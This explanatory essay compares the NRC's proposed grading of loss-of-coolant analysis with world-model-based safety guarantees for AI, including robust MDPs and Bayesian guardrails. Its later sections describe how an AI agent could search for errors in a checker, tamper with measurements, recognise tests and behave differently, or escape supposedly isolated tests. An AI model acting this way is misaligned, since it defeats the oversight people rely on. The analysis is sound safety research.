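The NRC used a baseline break frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The 95th percentile of the panel's estimates reached this frequency at inside diameters of 6 to 10 inches in pressurized water reactors and 13 to 20 inches in boiling water reactors. The NRC then increased the break size to allow for uncertainty in the elicitation, causes of failure the panel had not considered, and pipes especially prone to damage.

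For pressurized water reactors, the NRC set the transition break size at the flow area of the largest pipe other than the main loop pipes, because the panel considered the main loop pipes much less likely to break than the others. That largest pipe is the surge line, which connects a main loop pipe to the tank that controls the pressure. Its inside diameter is typically 10.1 to 11.2 inches, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop pipes, and its wall is much thinner. For boiling water reactors, the NRC chose the larger of the feedwater and decay heat removal pipes inside the containment building. These are typically 18 to 24 inches in diameter.

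The area counts only once, as if water left through only one end of the broken pipe. A double-ended rupture of a 30-inch pipe has an area of 2 · π · 15², or about 1,410 square inches, while a single opening 11.2 inches across has an area of about 99 square inches. The full requirements would thus apply only to breaks up to about 7% of the largest area they now cover.

The NRC also considered other causes of a break. Valves that stick open and seals that blow out cause only small leaks. Workers lift most heavy loads during refuelling, when the circuit is not under pressure. A rare, strong earthquake could break a main pipe directly only if the pipe already had a crack about 30% of the way through the wall and 145 degrees around the circumference.

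An earthquake could also break a pipe indirectly by destroying the supports under a pump or steam generator. Studies of two plants estimated the frequency of such breaks at about 10⁻⁶ per year, but the NRC acknowledges that the result depends strongly on the plant. Studies after the Fukushima accident have since noticeably changed the estimated earthquake hazard at some sites. The proposal would therefore require each applicant to assess indirect failures with current data.

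### Is the old estimate still valid?

The NRC recently checked the estimate in several ways. It calculated how cracks would grow in four representative pipes over 80 years, and the panel's estimates matched or exceeded the resulting break frequencies. It compared operating experience from 1970 to 2004 with experience since 2005 and found lower frequencies for large breaks in the later period. It also questioned its own specialists and two members of the original panel, who found no general problem that would undermine the estimate.

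Operating experience is the most independent of these checks, but it is indirect. The recorded ruptures in the reactor circuit were few and all smaller than a 2-inch pipe, so the NRC had to model how often cracks and leaks would develop into large breaks. The interviews add less, because two of the people questioned had taken part in the study they were judging.

Operating experience alone could hardly confirm a frequency of 10⁻⁵. If no break occurs in N reactor-years, the 95% upper bound on the frequency is the value of f for which

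e^(−f·N) = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / N

Lowering this bound to 10⁻⁵ would require 100 reactors to run for 3,000 years without a large break, so any claim of this kind depends on models and expert judgement.

The estimate also assumes that operators keep inspecting their pipes, for example once every ten years. Some in the industry want longer intervals, but the NRC says it is unknown how these would affect the break frequencies. Its proposal would require operators to inspect a sample of the welds in pipes larger than the transition break size to find unexpected damage.

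Because the panel estimated typical frequencies rather than upper limits for every plant, each applicant would have to show that the transition break size suits its own plant. A draft guide, DG-1428, would let an operator do this by citing inspection and ageing programmes that the NRC has already approved, usually without further justification. Reactors that were not authorised to operate under Part 50 at the end of 2015, including the AP1000, fall outside the original study, so their owners would have to propose and justify their own break size.

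### What analysts could assume for larger breaks

The proposal relaxes the equipment assumptions and the treatment of uncertainty at the same time:

| | Up to the transition break size | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Additional failure | The worst single failure | None required |
| Offsite power | Lost | May be available |
| Equipment counted | Safety-related only | Other equipment too, under certain conditions |
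| Uncertainty of a realistic model | Quantified, with 95% probability of meeting the criteria | Not required |

One condition for counting other equipment is that operators could quickly restore its power by hand after an outage, for instance within about 30 minutes. Restoring power that late would not help in the first few minutes of a large break, when the cladding is hottest. The NRC describes the condition as an additional layer of defence for managing severe accidents. Much of the benefit in the nominal calculation would come from assuming that the power never fails.

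For these larger breaks, the NRC defines "best-estimate" as modelling under expected, nominal operating conditions "without biases or uncertainties". This is the IAEA's fourth option and differs from BEPU. In the CSAU demonstration, the mean with biases for the second reflood peak would have given a margin of 670 degrees, while BEPU gave 348. If a nominal result lay exactly at the limit, and errors in either direction were equally likely, the real temperature would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

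"Without biases" is also ambiguous. It presumably forbids deliberate pessimism, but it could be read as allowing analysts to omit corrections for known errors in the code. In the demonstration, those corrections and the other biases raised the same mean by 131 degrees. Since the NRC also calls for "unbiased" analyses, the phrase is best read as still requiring analysts to correct known errors. The final rule could make this explicit.

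The proposal does not fit well with DG-1454. A break with a frequency just below 10⁻⁵ falls in the draft guide's middle category, for which analysts must evaluate key uncertainties and cliff-edge effects. Under section 50.46a, they would not have to account for uncertainty in a realistic model of the same break. Yet section 50.46a starts to relax the requirements at a frequency ten times lower than the draft guide does. This looks like one of the contradictions that the advisory committee feared. The committee did not examine section 50.46a in its July letter, because it had advised the Commission on that subject in February 2025. The final rule is planned for December, which would leave little time for major changes.

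### Fuel that escapes from the rods

The immediate reason for reviving section 50.46a is a problem with heavily used fuel. During a loss of coolant, its pellets can break into fine fragments, which can escape when the cladding swells and bursts. Since 1973, US regulators have interpreted a coolable core as one in which the pellets stay inside the rods. A nominal calculation gives lower temperatures, so an operator might be able to show that no fuel escapes in the largest breaks. The NRC presents this as a solution until researchers have better data on whether escaped fuel can be cooled.

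This use of a nominal calculation needs care because bursting is a threshold effect. If many rods peak just below the temperature at which they would burst, a small error in the code could change the result from no escaped fuel to many burst rods. In that case, a check for cliff-edge effects would be more informative than the nominal temperature.

Section 50.46a would also replace the numerical limits in the acceptance criteria with requirements that the fuel stay coolable and that cooling continue for as long as necessary. The NRC took most of this wording from Framatome's comments on an earlier draft, but replaced a requirement about core temperature with one about coolability. The 2,200 °F limit would move to a guide, so that developers of new fuels could justify another value without an exemption. For breaks above the transition size, the NRC might accept brittle failure of some rods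 if the applicant showed that the core as a whole could still be cooled.

### Whether grading makes plants safer

Supporters of grading argue that excessive pessimism wastes effort. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British guide, accepts that design basis analysis must be conservative but finds over-conservatism relatively common. The symptoms of over-conservatism include safety cases that are larger, more complex and more expensive than expected.

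The NRC adds a safety argument that builds on the one it made in 1988 about diesel generators. If the requirements for the largest break were relaxed, an operator could adapt emergency equipment to smaller breaks, which are rare but more likely than the largest one. But the operator could also use the new margin to raise the reactor's power or the fuel's burnup, and the NRC acknowledges that a power increase could raise the overall risk.

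Under the proposal, the total increase in risk from changes that the new rule makes possible must therefore be very small. The operator has to add up the effects of successive changes instead of judging each one alone, because a series of acceptable increases could produce an unacceptable total. The NRC would review most changes but could approve an operator's process for making those with minimal effect on risk.

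The product f · p is less reliable for earthquakes, because the earthquake that breaks the pipe may also disable the equipment needed afterwards. The NRC expects that an earthquake strong enough to cause failures in the reactor circuit would also damage several parts of the emergency systems, so it concludes that the risk depends more on the strength of the equipment than on the transition break size. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the size unchanged, but it weakens the case for assuming working equipment and offsite power in the same accident. If the power supply fails in 1% of ordinary breaks but in nearly all breaks caused by earthquakes, an analysis that assumes power is available is of little use for the earthquake cases. The plant's risk assessment has to cover those separately.

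## Bounding or best estimate for AI guarantees that rest on an environment model

Some AI researchers want developers to show by calculation that an AI system is safe, much as reactor operators do for emergency cooling. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass unusually strict certification. They argue that AI systems on which safety depends as heavily should meet standards at least as high. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) said its Safeguarded AI programme would develop the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

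Both sources compare the level of assurance but contain little about how reactor calculations work. The closer parallels with Appendix K and BEPU are inferences from the reactor literature, not claims by these AI researchers.

### A proof inside a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee with three parts. An environment model, which they call a world model, describes how the world responds to the AI system's actions. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can check.

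Without an environment model, the verifier could only check how the system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove, for example, that software controlling a town's water supply never opens two particular valves at once. To prove whether opening one of them would flood a street, it would need a model of the pipes, the ground and the weather.

The proof is therefore only as good as the model. Roughly,

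chance of harm in the world ≤ chance of harm in the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

A proof can reduce the first term to zero, but it leaves the second unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of the second term. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, and the verifier has proved that the system meets the specification in the model, then the system will meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The second term corresponds to model discrepancy in BEPU, which extra code runs do not reduce.

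Engineers already write environment models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. For a system that deals with people or the economy, Dalrymple and colleagues think developers may have to learn the model from data, and they warn that many learned models are confidently wrong in new situations. They would put more trust in causal models that human experts have fully audited, and more still in models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says they remain hard to build.

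*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that a system learns from experience and that software can analyse formally. It cites research in which the error of a learned, simplified model can be measured. Such a measurement would help to bound the error in a predicted probability of harm. If the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε at each step, its probability of harm over n steps is off by at most n · ε. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 1% over 10,000 steps, ε must be no more than 10⁻⁶ in every situation the system can reach.

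### Bounding: safe in every model of a set

A bounding guarantee covers a whole set of environment models. Its usual mathematical form is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, and a function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The robust version replaces this function with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible functions. It judges a policy π, the rule by which an agent chooses actions, by the result under the worst function in the set. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as

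J_robust(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a factor, usually below 1, that discounts later ones. Discounting suits rewards better than safety. With γ at 0.99, harm at step 1,000 counts for about 0.004% of the same harm at the start. A safety guarantee can instead bound the probability of harm directly:

H(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of Pr(harm | π, P)

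If the true function is in the set, the real probability of harm cannot exceed H. Appendix K follows the same logic, but it prescribes most of the pessimistic assumptions in advance, and the result can be optimistic if one of them actually makes the predicted accident less severe. The robust calculation searches the set for the worst case for each policy, so nobody has to know beforehand which assumptions are pessimistic.

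That search is hard for sets of arbitrary shape, so researchers usually assume rectangularity, meaning that uncertainty in one part of the model is independent of uncertainty elsewhere. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes this independence between state-action pairs, while *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) assumes it only between states.

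Rectangularity can exaggerate the risk. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction, with a 5% chance of crashing when it flies against the wind and 1% when it flies with it. The total risk is about 6% whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set allows the wind to reverse between legs, so the worst case has a headwind both ways and a risk of almost 10%. A conservative reactor analysis makes a similar mistake if it combines worst values that cannot occur together.

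The set can be built from data. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it should contain all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the observations, and the worst-case result is related to percentile guarantees. If the method for building the set captures the true function 95% of the time, H is an upper bound on the real risk with 95% confidence, so bounding also involves a statistical estimate.

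*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) learns sets in this way and obtains guarantees on worst-case performance under the true, unknown function. It also explains why large environments need so many samples. A standard inequality shows that about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For a million such estimates to all hold at once with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 87,500 samples per estimate, or 87.5 billion in all.

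To address this, the paper builds a separate set for each part of the state. This is valid only if the parts change independently of each other. If they do, a state with six parts and ten possible values for each part needs 60 sets instead of a million.

Imprecise probability is a more general version of the same idea. Where the evidence does not justify a single probability, the analyst states a range, such as a 20 to 40% chance of rain, and uses whichever end is worse. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, for which no probability is available. A specification could then set an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, lists imprecise probability among the specialities of the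 teams working on this language.

### Best estimate: weighting models by the evidence

A best-estimate guarantee starts with several candidate models and weights each one by its prior plausibility and by how well it predicted the data D. The estimated risk is the weighted average:

Pr(harm | D) = Σ P(M | D) · Pr(harm | M)

The average can be too low if the true model has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is right. If the member with the right theory predicts harm and the majority does not, a vote gives the wrong answer. Following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but that member's theory may be barely compatible with the evidence.

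Their method combines the two strategies. It ranks the models by weight, from highest to lowest, and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of these plausible models. A guardrail, a program that checks actions before the agent takes them, can then reject any action whose bound is above a set limit.

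The mathematical guarantee depends on α. If M* is the true model, P(M*) its weight before any data arrived, and β the required confidence, then α must satisfy

α < (1 − β) · P(M*)

With probability at least β, the real risk then stays at or below the bound at all times and for all actions. The observations need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

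A simpler version uses the single model with the highest product of weight and harm probability. This version assumes independent observations and holds only after enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much.

Both versions require the true model to have some weight from the start. In the fuel conductivity error, the equivalent requirement may not have been met, because the analysts' ranges could leave out the true value for heavily used fuel. Bengio and colleagues hope that bounds based on partial explanations could avoid the need for one model that is right about everything, but they leave this as an open problem.

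### Both strategies applied to 10,000 decisions

Suppose an AI agent controls a town's water pumps for 10,000 steps, and the town accepts a 5% chance of serious harm over that period. Engineers have three candidate models, which they first considered equally plausible. After they see some data, the weights are 90%, 9% and 1%. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Weight | Harm per step | Harm over 10,000 steps | Steps before the risk reaches 5% |
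|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0% | 51,000 |
| B | 9% | 10⁻⁵ | 9.5% | 5,100 |
| C | 1% | 10⁻³ | over 99.9% | 51 |

The fourth column is calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of harm at each step and n is the number of steps. The best-supported model gives a risk of 1% and the weighted average is 2.8%, so the agent would pass on either estimate. It would fail on a bound over all three models, which puts the risk close to 100%.

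With the hybrid method, the verdict depends on the confidence the engineers require. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. At α = 0.015, the method keeps A and B and drops C, which gives a bound of 9.5%. For 98% confidence, α must be below 0.0067. The method then keeps C, and the bound on the harm per step rises a hundredfold.

The engineers also have to compound the risk under each model before averaging across the models. If they average first, they get a risk per step of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which compounds over 10,000 steps to 11% instead of 2.8%. That calculation treats every step as a new draw from the three models, when the same model is right throughout. The error is cautious in this case, but the 2.8% is not very reassuring either. More than a third of it comes from a model that the engineers give only a 1% chance of being right, so the answer depends heavily on how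 well they know that 1%.

Suppose the engineers have proved that the agent never causes harm in their model. If the model has a 10⁻⁵ chance of being wrong at each step, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues guarantees only a 90.5% chance of meeting the specification over 10,000 steps, so the risk could still be as high as 9.5%, the same as with model B.

Testing could replace some of the modelling. To show with 95% confidence that the harm per step is no more than 10⁻⁶, the number N of independent runs without harm must satisfy

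(1 − 10⁻⁶)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≈ 3 million

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is the same reasoning as in Wilks's formula, which gives about 63% confidence in that claim.

The engineers could also test whole deployments of 10,000 steps. They would need 299 deployments without harm to show that the risk over a deployment is at most 1%. That is again about three million steps, but the steps within a deployment would no longer have to be independent. If they ran these tests in a simulator, the results would include the simulator's errors. If they ran them on real pumps and the true rate was 10⁻⁵ per step, they should expect about 30 harmful events.

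### What a wide set of models costs in usefulness

The last column of the table shows how caution reduces the number of steps the agent may take. If the engineers keep model C, the agent may take 51 steps before the possible risk reaches 5%, compared with 51,000 under model A. A large enough set of models would rule out every policy except those that do nothing, and even those might fail if the pumps need someone to run them.

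Bengio and colleagues measured this effect in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if the reward at any step exceeded a threshold. The agent did not know which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each of several guardrails.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail kept many models and rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes the reverse.

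In this game, the hybrid had no clear practical advantage over averaging. A theorem supports the hybrid, but only for very small α. With 1,024 equally likely rules, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, and at values that small the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The test was also easy for the method, because the true rule was always among the candidates.

The experiment also showed how an average can mislead. At high α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guaranteed, but the overestimates came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, it usually underestimated the risk.

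The choice of limit also matters. A guardrail given the true rule still allowed frequent explosions when the limit was 10% per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps amounts to a 93% risk overall.

### Critics of world-model guarantees

The most basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover's Mars landing. Engineers formally verified that internal bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so about 80% of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

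Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that to predict how a new virus would affect a person, developers would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such proposals assume something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write formally verified software, but considers this no substitute for making general AI systems safe.

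In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader argues that Dickson has replaced the proposals with harder ones. For instance, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that checks each order against a list does not need to simulate a body. That answers the objection for known pathogens, but a list would not cover a dangerous sequence nobody has identified.

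Dickson further argues that engineers obtain estimates of failure rates, never guarantees, while advocates of these methods hope to prove a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe disputes this description because the specification may include probabilities of harm. Reactor licensing partly supports both. A 95/95 bound proves nothing about the plant, as Dickson would expect, yet regulators have licensed reactors on such estimates for decades. They could do so because they had measurements to test the estimates against.

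*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be accurate without predicting the exact temperature. The aim is a sound over-approximation, a model loose enough to include whatever actually happens. The reply describes a table-tennis robot trained in a simulator that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beat some human players, which shows that a simplified model can be good enough for a task. But the reply concedes that the simplification had no certified error bound, so it is weak evidence that sound models are feasible.

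A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build sound models that are still tight enough to be useful. This objection is hard to answer without a working example in an open environment. The critic also supports monitoring AI systems during use, but says monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That does not follow, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can show when it is wrong.

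Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But a system pursuing a goal only has to predict what matters to its plan, while a safety model has to include every harmful side effect. Humans may also be unable to inspect the system's own model.

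ARIA has narrowed its plans. It originally aimed to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, and that AI has advanced faster than expected. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Ammann justifies this choice by saying that cybersecurity is urgent and technically promising. Cybersecurity also suits the method, because software follows written rules more closely than people or cells do.

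### Where the comparison with reactors fails

An AI agent may search for errors in the model used to check its plans, unlike the water in a reactor's cooling circuit, which does not seek out errors in the safety code. Suppose that a checker wrongly passes 0.1% of dangerous plans. If an agent tries 5,000 such plans and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.3%. An error rate measured on randomly chosen plans is also a poor guide to the error rate on plans that such a search would find.

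A bound that holds for every action at once does not have this weakness, which is a strong argument for bounding and for the hybrid. However, a practical system would have to approximate the weights, probably with a neural network, and the approximation can have exploitable errors. Bengio and colleagues ask, without answering, how developers could be sure an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

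An agent might also interfere with the measurements. Bengio and colleagues compare a model in which a signal means harm has happened with one in which it means only that a device has recorded harm. As long as the device works, no data can distinguish the two. If α is small enough, the cautious set will probably keep both models, and the agent could avoid tampering if one of them treats tampering as harmful. In LOFT the thermocouples also disturbed what they measured, but this was a fixed physical effect that researchers could study separately.

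People change their behaviour in response to an AI system, whereas a large loss of coolant is over before operators can help. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them, which would undermine the evidence from the million-mile test. They propose specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. But if the set allows every nearby driver to swerve at any moment, no moving car can meet that requirement. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, especially for an AI system able to exploit it.

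Reactor analysts also know which accidents to calculate. The rules specify a range of pipe breaks, and grading accidents by frequency requires at least a rough estimate of how often each kind occurs. There is no agreed list of accidents for an AI agent that works on open-ended tasks, so nobody can estimate how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that conditions will change after testing.

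AI also has no counterpart to UPTF or LOFT. Developers can test a weaker AI system or use a simulated environment, but they have no accepted scaling groups for determining which results carry over to a stronger system in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might recognise a test by features that occur only in testing and behave differently. The boundary of a test can also be uncertain. In several cases in 2026, agents reached real computer systems from tests that their developers thought were isolated.

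Finally, an assumption that is pessimistic for one policy may not be pessimistic for another. An agent that decides when to warn a town about floods should warn early and often if residents are slow to react, but rarely if false alarms make them stop listening. Reactor analysts have the same difficulty with break flow, but they can try a few values and check each result against a single temperature limit. A robust calculation can include both kinds of resident, but there may be no policy acceptable for both.

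These differences matter less for narrow systems. A controller for a known machine in a closed building has a limited set of actions, few people around it and faults that engineers can list. Its developers can also test it at full scale.

### Which practices carry over

Several reactor practices do not depend on physics and could apply to environment models with little change. The table separates comparisons that AI researchers have made from those inferred from the reactor record.

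| Established practice | Counterpart for an AI system | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant states its assumptions and the regulator challenges them | Publish the environment model and specification for outside review | Dalrymple and colleagues, for safety-critical industries generally |
| Several independent layers of protection | Monitor the system in use and keep a backup controller | Dalrymple and colleagues, from safety engineering and cybersecurity |
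| Freeze the code before testing it | Test and deploy the same version of the agent and the model | Inference |
| Check uncertainty ranges at a second facility | Check the model's uncertainty in an environment that supplied none of its data | Inference |
| Fix the number of runs and the seed in advance | Do the same for safety tests, with an outsider choosing the seed | Inference |
| Report errors and recalculate | Recalculate every guarantee that relies on a faulty model | Inference |

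The check at a second facility may be the most valuable. In PREMIUM, about one in three measurements at the new facility fell outside the predicted bands, although the participants were experienced and the physics was similar. Developers of an environment model could run the same kind of trial by setting the model's uncertainty with data from some hospitals or power grids, predicting what happens at others, and counting how often the predictions fail. If a set of models misses a third of the new observations, it cannot support a 95% claim.

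Freezing is harder for AI than for a reactor code. A system that continues to learn after deployment is no longer the one its developers tested, and an updated model may have new errors. One compromise, based on the NRC's graded approach, is to require only the tests whose results they could affect for small updates and a full review for larger ones. However, it is difficult to predict which of a neural network's behaviours an update could affect.

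Monitoring can partly compensate for a poor model. Dalrymple and colleagues would compare observations with the model's predictions and, when the two disagree, switch to a trustworthy backup rather than shut down, since shutting down the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, over as few as two time steps, that a simpler controller could still return the system to safety.

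Short horizons help reduce the total risk if each new check uses fresh observations and can stop the system in time. They do not reduce it by themselves, because 5,000 periods of two steps still make 10,000 steps. In the pump example, a monitor that caught 90% of the model's errors before they caused harm would reduce a 9.5% risk to about 1%. This assumes that the backup works and that the agent does not favour the errors the monitor misses.

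A duty to report errors would need a clear trigger, like the NRC's 50 °F threshold. For an AI system, the trigger could be any observation that the environment model had rated very improbable, whether or not harm followed. Someone would also have to look for such observations. The NRC required the fuel code PRIME to be compared with new data every five years. That would be far too infrequent for AI systems that developers update every few months, but the developers could make the same comparison before each update.

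Dickson also argues that a person who receives a proof cannot easily tell whether it describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot at the other end of a connection, so such guarantees would need intensive physical inspections. Ammann treats this problem as unsolved and suggests that cryptographic proofs and secure hardware might help. Nuclear regulators also rely on both inspection and calculation.
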